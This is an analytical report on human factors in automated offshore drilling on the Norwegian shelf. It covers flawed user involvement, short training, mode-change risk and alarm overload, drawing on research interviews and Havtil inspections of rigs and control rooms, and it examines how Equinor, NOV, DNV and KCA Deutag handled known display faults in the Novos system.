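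The subcontractor did not primarily develop products and had little guidance. One informant recalled no guidelines on user friendliness, apart from the wish for something "commercial and user friendly". The subcontractor's engineers listed the information they needed, the oil company did its best to supply it, and the engineers were satisfied with what they got. But they knew little about work on an offshore drill floor, so they could not tell what was missing from their list. Asked how well they had understood the drillers' situation, one informant said that before the actual drilling "we knew little of that".

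The crew believed that the developers knew their work, and the developers believed they had the information they needed, so neither side had a reason to raise the matter.

Informants could also truthfully say that users had taken part from an early stage. A driller attended an early safety workshop, but the subcontractor designing the driller's screen did not. Drillers and toolpushers (who are in charge of the drilling crew) helped write the procedures, but only after the product was finished. "User involvement" in a project plan can mean as little as this, so it is more useful to know which users met which designers, and whether the designers could still change anything.

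The project also defined its users narrowly. It counted mostly the main contractor's operators, who were either highly educated engineers or specially trained staff, and partly the drillers. The project documents left out the rest of the drilling crew. Sætren and colleagues counted the whole crew as users because its members worked on equipment that affected the system.

The finished screen suited its designers better than its users. It gave no warning when someone entered an abnormal value, and the model behind it could not respond properly if data were entered incorrectly. The developers told the researchers they struggled to work out what information the drillers needed and how to present it. One said they lived "in a bubble". The companies had to correct errors and improve the screen after the system was in operation. Sætren and colleagues conclude that this probably cost much more than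 early changes would have, but they infer this from general research on project costs and give no figures.

They also report a shared belief among the developers that automation only reduces human error. The quotations support this less well than the other findings. One informant thought the system's safeguards would compensate for operators' mistakes, but another said that the technology was not "idiot proof" and could never be fully automated, which suggests that this informant expected people to keep making mistakes. The developers lacked an analysis of which mistakes people would make.

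Seven informants are enough to establish what the project did, particularly as the documents could confirm it, but too few to establish what developers in general believe. If one developer in five had thought carefully about drillers' errors, a random group of seven would include none of them about 21% of the time (0.8⁷). The group was also not random, because the researchers chose people for their part in the project and two others they approached could not take part. Sætren and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have interviewed enough people, although the later interviews brought up little that was new.

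### Right in conventional drilling, wrong with the new method

After the system came into use, the crew made errors that could have lost the well. In one case, the driller did something that would have been correct in conventional drilling because, an informant explained, he "was thinking conventional". In another, a crew member shut the system down by opening a valve at a point when doing so would also have been correct in conventional drilling. The new method sometimes required the exact opposite of the usual action.

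Managed pressure drilling illustrates how this is possible, though the study does not say whether its system was of that kind. The usual way to check for a kick is to stop the pumps and see whether mud still flows out of the well. In the earlier example with the lighter mud, a driller who stopped the pumps and opened the well would lose both the friction and the surface pressure that replaces it. The pressure at the bottom would fall 11 bar below that of the fluids in the rock, so the check itself would cause a kick.

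These errors do not fit Bainbridge's account, in which operators fail because their skill has faded. The crew's skill was intact but wrong for the new system, so more practice in conventional drilling would have made the errors more likely. The situation was also familiar to the crew, who had done the same thing many times. It was unexpected only for the designers, who had imagined the work differently from the way the crew did it. Some trouble in "unexpected" situations therefore comes from old habits that the designers did not know about, rather than from a selection effect or a loss of readiness. This trouble should be worst when a system is new or when a crew moves between automated and conventional rigs.

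The informant's phrase does not explain why the driller made the error. The psychologist James Reason, whose work Sætren and colleagues use, distinguishes slips, in which a person does something unintended, from mistakes, in which the person carries out a wrong plan. The driller may have known what the new method required and acted from habit, or may have believed that the conventional action was still right. Better teaching can correct a false belief, but it does little to stop a person from acting on habit under pressure. Preventing the habitual action would require designers to block it or make the system require confirmation. The study has only the developers' later account of the driller's thinking, so nobody can tell which remedy this driller needed.

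Designers can build a control that blocks a wrong valve only if they know that somebody might open it. Informants told the researchers that the designers should have foreseen some of these errors. This admission is good evidence for the study's main conclusion, because the informants had reason to defend the project. An analyst doing a task analysis might have found the valve, because asking who normally touches the valves during drilling would have led to the crew members whom the project had left out of its list of users.

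The project ended in an evacuation of the platform. Sætren and colleagues (2016) regard the development group's decisions as latent errors, meaning mistakes made long before an incident by people far from it. They do not explain how the evacuation came about or connect it to the driller's error or the opened valve. Saghafian, Sætren and colleagues (2025), in *Human Factors and Design Principles for Safe Remote Operations*, add that the platform stayed closed for several months. They state more firmly that a process that involved users too little led to the evacuation and shutdown. Because the 2016 paper gives no sequence of events to support this, it supports only the weaker claim that poor knowledge of the users contributed.

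### Three days in a simulator

The training followed the project's view of who its users were.

| Group | Counted as users in the project documents | Training |
|---|---|---|
| The main contractor's operators | Yes, mainly | Already well trained in the technology |
| Drillers | Partly | Three days in a simulator |
| The rest of the drilling crew | No | Two days in a classroom, on how to rig the equipment |

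Toolpushers took the simulator course with the drillers. The simulator resembled the real equipment but did not match it exactly. Informants said the rest of the crew got less training because automation left them with less to do. This reasoning confuses the amount of work with the damage an error can do, since a crew member with only one valve to open during an operation can still open it at the wrong time.

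Both courses took place several months before the drilling. The crew probably kept drilling conventionally in between, so every shift would have reinforced years of habit while the responses they had learned in three days of training faded.

The driller who made the error belonged to the better-trained group, so three days in a simulator were not enough to prevent it. The study cannot show how many days would have been enough, or whether the same three days would have worked just before the start. One developer told the researchers that future projects would train the whole crew, and closer to the operation.

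### Ten interviews about two later projects

*Challenges and Opportunities of Implementing the Operators' Perspective* (Holen, Aalberg and Johnsen, 2023) provides a check on whether these problems were peculiar to one installation. It analyses interviews with 27 professionals about two later projects. The number of interviews is misprinted as "12 ten", but a 2020 report by Johnsen and colleagues on the same interviews gives ten. That report's breakdown of the informants adds up to 25 people rather than 27: 14 from five system suppliers, six from two oil companies, three from a rig owner and two independent human factors experts.

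By those figures, more than half of the interviewees came from the suppliers, and three came from the company that would normally employ the drillers. Some interviews were with groups, where people may hesitate to criticise a project in front of colleagues. A note-taker attended and the researchers wrote a summary afterwards, whereas Sætren and colleagues had recorded and transcribed their interviews with the developers. The regulator paid for the work and helped to choose the projects and the questions.

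The first project developed automated drilling control, and those involved called it a software project. It included a digital twin, a computer model of the well that runs on live data, to support the driller's decisions and control the equipment. The second, called Performinator, used five electric robots to handle pipes and planned to move the driller's cabin to the other side of the rig, where the driller would watch the drill floor by camera. Some suppliers wanted to relieve the crew of detailed control, while others openly aimed to remove people in the long run. In both projects, the driller still had to monitor continuously and decide what to do when the automation stopped.

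Johnsen and colleagues do not say which of the two projects their findings come from, and some findings draw on informants' experience of earlier projects. This protects the informants but makes the results harder to use. A complaint that people cannot tell what the system is doing has different implications for a program that calculates pressure limits than for a robot that lifts pipe.

### More screens, more alarms and systems left off

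Informants described drilling cabins in which one supplier had made the screens, another the process control and a third the robots, each with its own layout and logic. When something went wrong, the crew could need time just to find out which system had the problem. The suppliers were competitors and had little interest in sharing bad experiences. One project therefore chose a single main supplier, which informants considered essential to its success. Having a single main supplier greatly reduces the coordination needed, since with five suppliers there are ten pairs whose products may have to work together.

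Projects often added the new systems' alarms to the existing ones without reviewing the whole set, and not every project had a budget for such a review. One informant said that if the old system had 100 alarms, the new one would have 100 too. Users found some of the new alarm texts impossible to understand and spent a long time searching for the fault, though the wording improved after they complained. Johnsen and colleagues point out that automation lets a crew drill closer to the limits. The crew then has less time to interpret an unclear alarm if the automation fails.

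Crews sometimes switched systems off when they could have used them, which Parasuraman and Riley call disuse. Holen and colleagues suggest low understanding or low confidence as the reason, but the interviews do not rule out simpler explanations. Both these crews and the one in the four-year study knew too little about how their systems worked to judge when to rely on them. The problems seemed opposite because the crew in the four-year study trusted its system before using it.

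The systems could also switch themselves off on reaching an operating limit, and the driller then had to decide what to do next. Users in the pilot trials thought one of the greatest risks of the new technology was that they might not understand what the system would do next. Holen and colleagues conclude that drillers had to make such decisions with impaired situation awareness. The 2020 report is more cautious about the same interviews, stating that informants did not describe difficulties with the transition between automatic and manual control, but that users felt they were getting less manual experience. Some said that the job was becoming more and more like control-room work.

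This difference matters for judging whether operators have become less ready. The interviews support the view that drillers practise less and worry about losing track of the process, but they do not describe a series of takeovers that went badly. The lack of such accounts does not prove that handovers went well, because people may fail to notice their own loss of awareness, as Endsley's sources suggest, or may not mention it in front of colleagues. It would still be wrong to cite these interviews as evidence that handovers went badly.

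### Training left until the end

Developers and companies in these projects also tended to think about training only when the system was nearly finished. One supplier saw no need to train the crew once the robots arrived. None of the projects seems to have had a standard way to decide whether someone was competent to use the system. One company sent drilling supervisors offshore without training in the new systems because it had planned badly for holidays and stand-ins.

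That failure is easy to overlook when a project counts the people it has trained. If 90% of the people who might work on a rig have taken the course, each shift needs five people, and untrained people are spread at random, about 41% of shifts will include at least one untrained person (1 − 0.9⁵). One may be enough to cause a problem, as the opened valve in the earlier study showed. Offshore crews also change rigs and employers, and automated systems differ between rigs, so a course for one system may not prepare a driller for the next.

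Crew members asked for simulator training in situations near the limits of the automation, where they had the least experience. Such training was rare, and informants in one interview said they had not got far enough to think about it. Johnsen and colleagues also found little or no training of whole teams. Informants gave the expense of simulators as a possible reason. However, the same report mentions a great deal of training ashore, in classrooms and simulators, and a wish to have an instructor on the rig for the first months.

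One supplier had built a full-scale test site with the robots that the rig would use. Crews practised normal procedures there, as well as taking over by hand when the robots could not determine what was happening. They also learned that the robots had to move more slowly near people because the cameras were poor at detecting people. This training is closer to what Bainbridge recommended than a course on how to start the system. After the system was introduced, a rig owner also sent a team round the rigs to see whether crews used it as intended and understood what it was supposed to do. Such visits can reveal a misunderstanding before it leads to an error, which a course held months earlier cannot do.

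### Where users took part early

The clearest example of failed development is a pipe-handling robot from an earlier project. Its makers had not involved the users enough, the crew refused to use it, and the company sent it back to shore. Informants also blamed poor user involvement for other advanced and expensive systems that nobody ever used. They described other projects that companies had dropped after users commented on them at the drawing stage, when abandoning a bad idea costs comparatively little.

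The crew that refused the robot and the crew that accepted everything both learned about the design too late to improve it. The one advantage of refusal was that the failure was visible at once and did not endanger a well.

One of the two later projects did better. The supplier worked in short rounds, showing each version to users and changing it in response to their comments. Informants said that later versions were almost unrecognisable compared with the first. They attributed this partly to the contract having no fixed price. New needs kept appearing as people tried the system, and under a fixed price each one would have started an argument about who should pay. Management also gave the developers time to talk to users. In one case, developers had several weeks of working time for systematic interviews with experienced users, and the researchers heard that this improved the system.

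Human factors experts said that in the industry generally, by contrast, projects often called them in when only about 10% of the work remained, too late to change the basic design. One supplier complained that people in the oil industry understood little about what robots can and cannot do, which made it hard to discuss the design with them.

The case for involving users early is reasonable but rests mainly on the satisfaction of people who took part. Nobody measured whether drillers using the better-developed system made fewer errors or took over faster. It is also unclear from the published accounts whether the single supplier, the flexible contract and the early user involvement belonged to the same project, so their effects cannot be separated. Other research does not supply the missing evidence. Saghafian and colleagues searched for studies of successful design in transport and petroleum,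 and from the 378 publications left after screening they selected nine on petroleum for full analysis. They acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence about specific design interventions.

How a project involves users matters as well as when it involves them. Johnsen and colleagues warn against tests that only seek approval from a few users, and recommend systematic tests that look for weaknesses. The crew in the four-year study would probably have passed an approval test easily. In a better test, drillers would work as they normally do, including doing things that are wrong under the new method, while observers watched how the system responded.

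Agreement between these studies deserves limited weight because they cover only three main projects. Sætren's thesis and papers all concern one project, and the 2020 report and the 2023 paper use the same set of interviews. Holen and colleagues also knew and cited the earlier study, which may have influenced what they looked for. Still, different people on different projects described late training and designers who knew too little about the work. The problem appears to have lasted. SINTEF (2025) quotes a 2024 analysis by Bergh and colleagues that found a lack of focus on human factors in both development projects and operations.

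Some companies may have treated human factors mainly as something to show the regulator. In one account in the 2020 report, an oil company hired consultants to improve the human factors work in a project before an audit. When the audit did not take place, the company saw no reason to continue the work.

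## Inspections of displays, alarms and training on rigs

Havtil's inspectors have examined what happens on working rigs once a crew uses a system every day, which interviews with developers and trial users do not show. The inspectors can also require companies to hand over documents. They inspected automated drilling control (ADC) on the mobile rig Transocean Enabler in October 2021 and on Askepott in March 2022, when each rig was drilling for Equinor. In 2024 Havtil also reviewed the alarm systems in every driller's cabin on the Norwegian shelf.

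### How an inspection works

Havtil begins an inspection by writing to the company, stating the aim and the regulations concerned. The inspectors read manuals, procedures and risk analyses, and the company presents its work at a kick-off meeting. On the rig, they interview staff, watch people use the systems and sample the company's records. Three inspectors conducted 13 interviews on Enabler. Four inspectors covered Askepott, conducting 14 interviews, some of them at operations centres, and later questioning Equinor's own specialists. Each team combined knowledge of automation, drilling and organisational safety.

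Petroleum Safety Authority Norway's *Report of an audit of technology development* (2021), which covers Enabler, defines two kinds of finding. A non-conformity is a breach of the regulations that the inspectors can establish. If they suspect a breach but lack the information to establish it, they record an improvement point. The company must explain how it will deal with each non-conformity and give its assessment of each improvement point. Havtil publishes the report and can issue an order if a breach is serious.

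The inspectors recorded six non-conformities on Enabler and seven on Askepott. These counts don't measure how safe the rigs are, because non-conformities vary in what they cover. One about the displays on Askepott is based on eleven separate observations, while one on Enabler includes an unfinished job description.

Inspectors can check one account against another. At the kick-off meeting for Askepott, they heard that staff on board would know about the risk assessments, but interviews showed that supervisors and crew knew little about them. Senior managers on Enabler said mentoring was established practice, but the inspectors found that people in several roles had no mentor.

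Inspections are therefore good evidence of the conditions in which people work, but not of how often those conditions lead to harm, because a breach can last for years without an accident. Inspectors look for breaches, so their reports give less space to features that work well. They also write that "several" people had a problem without giving a number, and they did not ask the crew of a rig without ADC the same questions.

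### Supervising through two sets of screens

Kristian Solheim Teigen, who led both inspections, told a safety conference that the operator used to carry out the operation and now arranges for the system to carry it out (Teigen, 2024, *Oppfølging av automatiserte operasjoner*). Petroleum Safety Authority Norway found that the written procedures on Askepott consisted largely of checklists for setting up the system. The procedures did not explain what the operator should monitor or control once the system was running, or how the driller and the onshore support staff should work together.

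Setting up was difficult. The companies had added Novos to an existing drilling control system, Cyberbase, and the two had separate screens with different layouts and colours. Operators had to enter many new parameters, often with related values in both systems, which made it harder to sort out problems during an automated operation.

The systems also presented the same information differently, including the drilling speed and the setting for weight on the bit. As a hypothetical example, one screen might show drilling speed in metres per hour and another in minutes per metre. A speed of 20 metres per hour would then appear as 3 minutes per metre on the second screen, and as drilling sped up, the first number would rise while the second fell. A driller would have less time to convert between them when something was going wrong.

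When the automation stopped, drillers could find it hard to identify the cause. The system gave error messages or did unexpected things that they did not understand. In several operations they struggled to predict what their corrective commands would do, and in several modes they had trouble returning to automatic after a failure. During a stoppage, the driller still had to attend to the well while trying to understand the software.

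The companies had introduced the system partly to improve situation awareness, but operators felt it distanced them from what was happening in the well. Some said they lost their "feel", or that it was hard to "remember" the well when they were monitoring more than doing. This fits Kaber and Endsley's explanation of how supervisors lose track of a process, but the inspectors did not test whether these drillers noticed changes in the well later than others would have.

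The inspectors praised the early design workshops in which operators on Enabler had helped to shape their screens. Unlike the Askepott report, the Enabler report does not list confusing displays. Early involvement may explain this difference, but the rigs also used different products. However, Transocean could not show any analysis of whether the screens reduced the risk of dangerous errors, and the workshops had not prevented problems with training, workload and alarms.

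The crew on Enabler had tracked the length of the drill string in a spreadsheet, which one named person was responsible for. After ADC was introduced, they used both the spreadsheet and a digital tool called eTally, and they disagreed about who was responsible for eTally. The crew uses the length of the string to work out how deep the bit is. If a stand were missing from one of the two records, the depths calculated from them would differ by about 30 metres.

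### When to go to manual

Supervisors and crew on Askepott went to manual control when they doubted that the system was working as intended or when it was too slow to meet their performance targets, so they changed modes frequently. On Enabler, automatic mode was expected to be the norm, and some interviewees said that the threshold for going to manual was high.

Some crews on Askepott switched to manual to save time, so switching is not necessarily a sign of distrust, which again shows that trust and reliance are different. A fallback that everyone knows how to use can also be sensible. Frequent changes keep drillers in practice, but the driller may misunderstand which system is controlling what at each change, as in the simulated mode confusion described earlier. A high threshold for switching means fewer changes, but the driller has less recent practice when each one happens, and it may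 happen later than it should.

Whether it is safer to change mode often or rarely depends on the number of changes and the chance of a dangerous mistake in each. Suppose one crew changes mode ten times a day and makes a dangerous mistake in one change out of 1,000, or about once every 100 days. Another crew changes mode once a week and, being less practised, makes such a mistake in one change out of 50, or about once every 50 weeks. If lack of practice raised the second crew's rate to one in ten, it would make a mistake about every ten weeks, which is more often than the first crew.

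Neither company had tried to work this out. People on both rigs knew little about the risk of changing mode, and the risk analyses covered little or none of it. KCA Deutag had once planned a measure for the change from automatic to manual mode, but cancelled it.

### Hours in the chair

On Enabler, an operator could sit in the control chair for three to six hours at a time, and sometimes for a whole shift. Interviewees said the mental strain of long sessions could affect their vigilance when using ADC. Neither Transocean nor KCA Deutag had set guidance on session length. The operator and the supervisor decided when to arrange relief, based on the activity on board and whether a competent replacement was available.

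Drillers talk to the crew, follow the drill floor and run several operations in parallel as well as watching displays, so Bainbridge's half-hour limit for watching a quiet display does not translate directly into a limit on time in the driller's chair. On Enabler, though, the crew did so much parallel work to get ahead of schedule that it could reduce their attention to the operation in progress. On Askepott, several people found it a burden that the suppliers were still developing the product while the crew was drilling with it.

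Staff shortages made it harder to limit working hours. Transocean often had too few people in its own pool to fill temporary gaps, so it hired agency staff. It did not require temporary staff to know the rig's particular systems, and senior managers on board judged each person case by case. When a replacement lacked the skills, permanent employees took over the demanding jobs, which could increase their workload and leave fewer people able to relieve them.

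Much of this could happen on a conventional rig, which may also have agency staff, long shifts and tight targets. The inspections show that Transocean introduced ADC without assessing how it would combine with the time pressure, temporary staff and shortage of skills, but they do not show that ADC caused the heavy workload. If ADC does make it harder to stay alert, it would be risky to discover this with a crew that is already stretched.

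### Learning on the job

Both contractors relied on training on the job. Interviewees on Enabler said nobody checked its quality, and Transocean had not specified when it should take place or what it should cover. On Askepott, the training was mostly help with problems as they came up, and there was no standard for when someone had learned enough. The staff could not operate the systems independently and relied on trainers they reached through a digital service.

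People trained this way learn from the problems that happen to occur while a trainer is available, so they are least likely to have practised the rarest failures. If a failure occurs on average once in 500 shifts, someone who trains over 40 shifts has about an 8% chance of seeing it (1 − 0.998⁴⁰). A simulator can produce the failure on demand, but people who joined either rig after the first crew received little practical training of that kind.

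The first crew on Askepott took their courses too early. The technology and its screens were unfinished, and the system did not work as intended. The course material also seemed unfinished and did not match what people later found on the rig. Some of what the crew learned was out of date before they could use it, and the suppliers kept changing functions and screens afterwards. The early training in Sætren's study failed for a different reason, because the crew had months to forget what they had practised on a nearly realistic simulator.

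Long periods could also pass between operations that used the automated systems, and the crew lost their skill in operating them. Practice on the joysticks alone would not have helped, because this was a different skill from the manual control that Bainbridge worried operators would forget.

An inspection in January 2026 suggests that the difficulty lasts. Havtil (2026) inspected the control room and driller's cabin on the Johan Sverdrup field more than six years after Novos arrived there. Staff described Novos as useful but complex. Some of its many start-up parameters had standard values that were easy to find, while others depended on preference and took experience to set. The first users had attended the supplier's course, but later ones learned on the job, and several new operators had recently arrived with no experience of Novos. Havtil recorded this as an improvement point, meaning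 that it suspected a breach but could not establish one.

### The missing analyses

The weaknesses in screens, mode changes and training have in common that nobody had studied the work. KCA Deutag had done no task analysis, workload analysis or function allocation analysis for Askepott. Function allocation analysis examines which tasks should go to the machine and which to people. The contractor had identified the driller's workload as a risk that could lead to human error, but had not followed it up systematically for three years. It cancelled one measure that called for a human factors analysis.

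The companies had analysed the technology, and sometimes started with the right question. A HAZOP session on Novos was supposed to identify new hazards from combining it with the existing control system. Its most important recommendation was instead that the companies should work closely together, clarify who did what, and phase the system in efficiently to realise its potential. The HAZOP for the pipe with a built-in data cable described technical faults in detail and mostly gave the consequence as "loss of communication". It did not cover what the driller would do if the data dropped out or became unreliable during an operation.

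Teigen suggested that automation can move attention away from operational risk and towards the risk that a project will not deliver, which is mainly financial. The Novos session fits that description. In his slides, Teigen also contrasted the usual promise that robots will do the dirty, dull and dangerous jobs with companies' practice of automating what machines do well and what is profitable, and relying on an experienced person to step in when the technology cannot cope. Bainbridge made nearly the same argument from theory four decades earlier.

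Linn Iren Vestly Bergh, who took part in both inspections, analysed the findings with Teigen and other colleagues in a 2024 paper. Their conclusion about the lack of attention to human factors, which SINTEF quotes, agrees with earlier research. The inspections add to that research by covering systems in ordinary use and drawing on documents as well as interviews. But the inspectors set out to examine human factors and knew the earlier work, so the agreement is weaker support than if a team with no such interest had found the same problems.

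After the two inspections, Havtil met regularly with the oil company, the contractors and the supplier. According to Teigen, the supplier then prioritized making the technology more robust over adding new functions.

### What makes an alarm load too heavy

An alarm should alert an operator to something that needs a response. On Askepott, the inspectors saw many alarms in Novos that had been active for a long time without anyone acknowledging them. Standing alarms like these make a new alarm harder to notice in the list, and an alarm that is already active cannot warn anyone if the same condition gets worse.

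The rate of new alarms also matters, and an average can hide the worst periods. A week has 1,008 ten-minute periods. If one alarm sounds in each of 1,000 of them and 200 sound in each of the other eight, the weekly average is only about 2.6 alarms per ten minutes. Yet for 80 minutes, probably when something has gone wrong, the operators have an alarm every three seconds. A company therefore needs a limit for the peak rate as well as for the average.

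Assessing the alarm load also requires knowing who receives the alarms. A driller's cabin normally has two or three control chairs, and each operator gets alarms from different machines. Twelve alarms in ten minutes may mean four for each of three operators, or ten for the driller and one for each of the other two.

KCA Deutag analysed the alarms on Askepott once a year, using a sample from one week. Its standard did not specify whether the rig had to be drilling that week. The analysis gave the total alarm load for the cabin rather than the load per operator, and it left out some of the alarm systems and the company's own limit for peak rates. It showed more standing alarms than the company allowed, but KCA Deutag had done nothing to remove unnecessary alarms since the rig came into operation.

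Another problem on Askepott was that other suppliers could install their own programs in Novos, but these programs had no access to its alarm system. If one of them detected a dangerous deviation, the driller would learn of it only after somebody at the onshore operations centre had noticed it, decided that it mattered and got through to a busy cabin by telephone. In a kick like the one in the earlier example, a call that takes three minutes would add 600 litres to the influx. A driller who assumes that nothing is wrong with the well because no alarm has sounded could make the error of omission that laboratory researchers describe.

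### Forty-two drillers' cabins

The 2024 review covered ten drilling contractors and 42 cabins, 24 on fixed platforms and 18 on mobile rigs. It mostly involved inspecting documents, with meetings to clarify some of them. Embergsrud (2026) compiled the results in *Rapport om alarmhåndteringssystemer i borekabin*. He had also been one of the inspectors on Askepott.

Havtil asked for a year and a half of alarm data, but only about 24% of the installations had any. Some cabins lacked a tool for analysing alarms, while others had one that nobody used. Where crews did use one, it covered only the main drilling control system. Some cabins had up to five complex control systems and up to eight monitoring systems. Nobody measured the alarms from the additional systems, and no company supplied figures on alarms that operators had hidden.

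Among the few installations with data, most met their own limits for new alarms but exceeded those for standing alarms. Dørum's earlier presentation of the same inspections, *Tilsyn med alarmhåndteringssystemer i borekabin*, states more broadly that most companies that monitored their alarms had a heavier alarm load than their own requirements allowed. Embergsrud's breakdown supports this only for standing alarms.

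Companies' limits on standing alarms varied widely. One of the two main guides to alarm systems recommends at most ten alarms standing for more than 24 hours, and the other recommends at most five. Some companies followed these recommendations, but others allowed up to 10 medium-priority and 80 low-priority standing alarms, so a cabin could meet its own limit with many times the recommended number.

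The recommended alarm limits, however, come from process plants on land, and Embergsrud points out that they may not suit a driller's cabin. Drillers control machines that interact, and their workload changes with the operation. Data from ten installations suggested that the alarm load was slightly higher and more even during tripping than during drilling. Exceeding a recommended limit therefore does not prove that a driller is overloaded. But the companies had not investigated which limits would be right, so they could not show that their own looser limits were safe.

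The installations with data were the ones that had set requirements and bought the tools to check them. They probably manage alarms better than the other three quarters, so alarm problems across the shelf may be worse than the figures show. Two years after inspectors criticised KCA Deutag's analysis on Askepott, Havtil found that the contractor had no overview of the alarm load and no performance requirements of its own on fixed platforms where it runs the drilling equipment. Odfjell had not set internal requirements for alarms on its platforms either, and Havtil ordered it to do so.

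Few companies had considered the alarms together with the rest of the driller's work. Only 13 of the 42 installations had carried out a human factors analysis based on actual operation, even though several had made major upgrades to their control systems. More than 66% of the companies had not assessed the total workload in the cabin. Some of those that had assessed it left out their own alarm data, so an analyst could judge the workload acceptable without counting one of its main parts.

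The companies reported few incidents directly connected with alarms. Operators sometimes overlooked alarms, especially when many came at once, and screens sometimes lost contact with the control system. The low number is only mildly reassuring, because a company that does not record which alarms were active will have difficulty discovering afterwards that the driller missed one. The regulator had earlier commissioned *Reporting of incidents in automated drilling systems* (Ottermo, Wille and colleagues, 2023), a preliminary study of how companies detect, register and report incidents in these systems.

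Drillers' cabins are not the only workplaces with too many alarms. Embergsrud's limited data suggest that they have fewer standing alarms than the central control rooms on the same continental shelf. Lloyd's Register's *Effective alarm management in the maritime industry* (2026) covers more than 40 million alarm-related events on 11 ships. Fewer than half of the ships met a benchmark of fewer than 30 alarms per hour, according to Professional Mariner's *New report details practical steps to reduce alarm overload*. The highest peak was 4,691 alarms in ten minutes, or nearly eight per second. Overload on this scale occurs without automated drilling, so the alarm findings on rigs should not count entirely against ADC.

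### Two control rooms in 2026

The central control room on Johan Sverdrup supervises oil and gas processing, not drilling, but its alarm rate has been measured, unlike that of most cabins. During normal operation, its operators received about six new alarms every ten minutes, above Equinor's own limit of four. That rate, about 36 per hour, would also exceed the benchmark for ships. When the field lost its power supply from land, so many alarms came that the operators could not keep track of them.

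Operators had coped partly by suppressing alarms that sounded often, which reduces noise but can also remove an important warning. Equinor stated in an internal application for an exemption from its alarm requirements that operators had overlooked important alarms because there were so many. This is stronger evidence than the alarm count because it shows that the load had affected what people noticed.

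The same control room had a function called One Button Startup, which runs the long start-up sequences for the processing plant. It saved time, but the main sequences worked poorly, and the operators had to find out which of them had stopped. They also had to watch the sequences while doing other work. They lost their overview and decided not to use central parts of the function. The drillers on Askepott had similarly struggled to find out why their system had stopped, and they too had gone back to manual operation. The problem is therefore not limited to drilling or to one supplier.

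In March 2026 inspectors visited the onshore control room near Bergen from which Equinor runs Valemon, an unmanned gas platform. Havtil's *Tilsyn med Valemon* (2026) reports that the same operators also monitor Hywind Tampen, a wind farm with 11 floating turbines. The platform and the wind farm have separate screens and alarm systems, and different parts of Equinor look after them.

The platform's system had more standing alarms than Equinor allowed, particularly in the "High" category. Nobody had counted the wind farm's alarms together with the platform's, so the total load on the operators was unknown. For example, if each system produced three alarms in ten minutes, each would be within a limit of four, but the operators would receive six. The operators found some of the wind farm's alarm texts unclear, but they were not involved in following up that alarm system.

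Their screens also no longer matched the physical plant. The Heimdal platform was gone, but nobody had corrected the screens and alarm texts for Valemon's interface with it. Blocks on safety functions directed at Heimdal had remained active since 2023. Some automatic sequences needed changes that neither Equinor nor the supplier Honeywell had the staff to make, and the operators had to bypass parts of the system to run the platform as they wanted.

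## Inspections of how companies divide responsibility

In 2019 DNV, a classification society that checks designs against rules and standards, found faults in the Novos display. Drillers on Askepott were still struggling with it when inspectors arrived in 2022, although at least three companies had known about the faults for years. The inspection reports on Askepott and Transocean Enabler describe who was supposed to deal with such risks, and how each company came to believe that another was doing so.

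### A display fault that nobody corrected

KCA Deutag, the drilling contractor on Askepott, at first acted correctly by registering DNV's finding as a non-conformity in its own system. The finding was discussed in a HAZOP session the same year, but shortly afterwards KCA Deutag closed it without changing anything. According to Petroleum Safety Authority Norway, it did so because NOV, the supplier, had given assurances that future upgrades would correct the display and had carried out an analysis using CRIOP, a Norwegian method for reviewing control rooms. KCA Deutag did not know what the analysis contained and could not get access to it. The inspectors found that the upgrades released since then were mostly small adjustments to the graphics.

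The inspectors' list of documents includes a CRIOP analysis comparing Novos with Cyberbase, the older control system on the rig, so the analysis very probably existed but the contractor, KCA Deutag, could not read it. Equinor had bought Novos, which left KCA Deutag with less power to demand the supplier's documents. But KCA Deutag could have left the non-conformity open until it had seen either the analysis or a corrected display. By closing it, KCA Deutag removed the record most likely to prompt somebody to check whether NOV had kept its promise.

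DNV based its verification partly on the assumption that somebody would assess the risks of operating with Novos, including the work procedures and the interaction with safety systems, but nobody did so systematically. A verifier has to make such assumptions because it cannot know how every rig will use a product, but somebody else then has to check them.

| Company | What it did about Novos | What was still missing |
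|---|---|---|
| Equinor (oil company) | Relied on tests of software, hardware and technical connections | Criteria for how people would use the system |
| NOV (supplier) | Analysed the display and promised upgrades | Upgrades that corrected the faults |
| DNV (verifier) | Checked the design and reported the display faults | The assessment of operations that it assumed others would make |
| KCA Deutag (drilling contractor) | Registered the display faults and discussed them in a HAZOP | A correction, and any analysis of the drillers' tasks |

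The inspectors attributed six of the seven non-conformities on Askepott to KCA Deutag and one to Equinor. On Enabler, they attributed five of the six to the drilling contractor, Transocean, and one to Equinor. The contractor holds the regulator's acknowledgement that the rig complies with the rules, so KCA Deutag had to answer for a display that Equinor had chosen and NOV had designed. Equinor's single non-conformity on Askepott concerned a decision that also affected many other rigs, so these counts do not measure each company's share of the blame.

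### What technology qualification has to show

That non-conformity concerned technology qualification, in which a company has to show that a new system meets requirements in real use. Norwegian regulations require criteria for developing, testing and using the system to protect health, safety and the environment. The system also has to fit the solutions already in place.

One criterion for Novos might have been that, during a realistic operation with the usual alarms, nine out of ten drillers can find out within a minute why the system has stopped. Testing whether Novos and the pumps exchange data correctly is also necessary, but it does not show whether drillers can find the cause of a stop.

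Companies often describe progress in qualification with a technology readiness level, a number that rises as a technology moves from an idea to proven use. The meaning of each level depends on the scale. On NASA's nine-level scale, level 4 means that components work together in a laboratory, whereas Equinor describes its own level 4 as "ready for first use". A technology at Equinor's level 4 has passed the tests that can be done before use. To take it further, somebody has to use it in real conditions, record what happens and compare the result with the criteria.

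A system can also reach a high level on such a scale even if nobody has tested whether people can work with it. A separate American standard therefore defines a Human Readiness Level. *Use of ANSI/HFES Human Readiness Level to Ensure Safety in Automation* recommends that human factors work start at the outset and include task analysis, workload analysis and continuous contact between developers and users.

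### Novos from the first contracts to eight facilities

Equinor first treated Novos as an upgrade of existing equipment rather than a development project. It began qualification two months after signing the contract to buy the system. Before qualification was complete, Equinor made installing and using Novos a requirement in its rig contracts with Odfjell and Transocean in 2018, Valaris in 2019 and Maersk in 2020.

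This order of events makes a bad test result harder to act on. A company that tests a product before committing to it loses only the money spent on the test if the result is bad, but once several contractors have agreed to install the product, a bad result means renegotiating contracts and delaying rigs. The inspectors do not state that this influenced anyone at Equinor, but it gave the company a strong reason to hope that qualification would find nothing serious.

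The qualification plan was sensible. It called for "multi use of proven technology after completed first use", which means trying the system in one place and learning from it before introducing it elsewhere. But Equinor counted a June 2019 factory acceptance test of the version for the Johan Sverdrup field as first use, and also relied on the existence of installation procedures and user manuals. A factory acceptance test checks software and hardware before delivery, without a well or a working crew. Nobody had installed or used Novos on Johan Sverdrup when Equinor went on to introduce it elsewhere.

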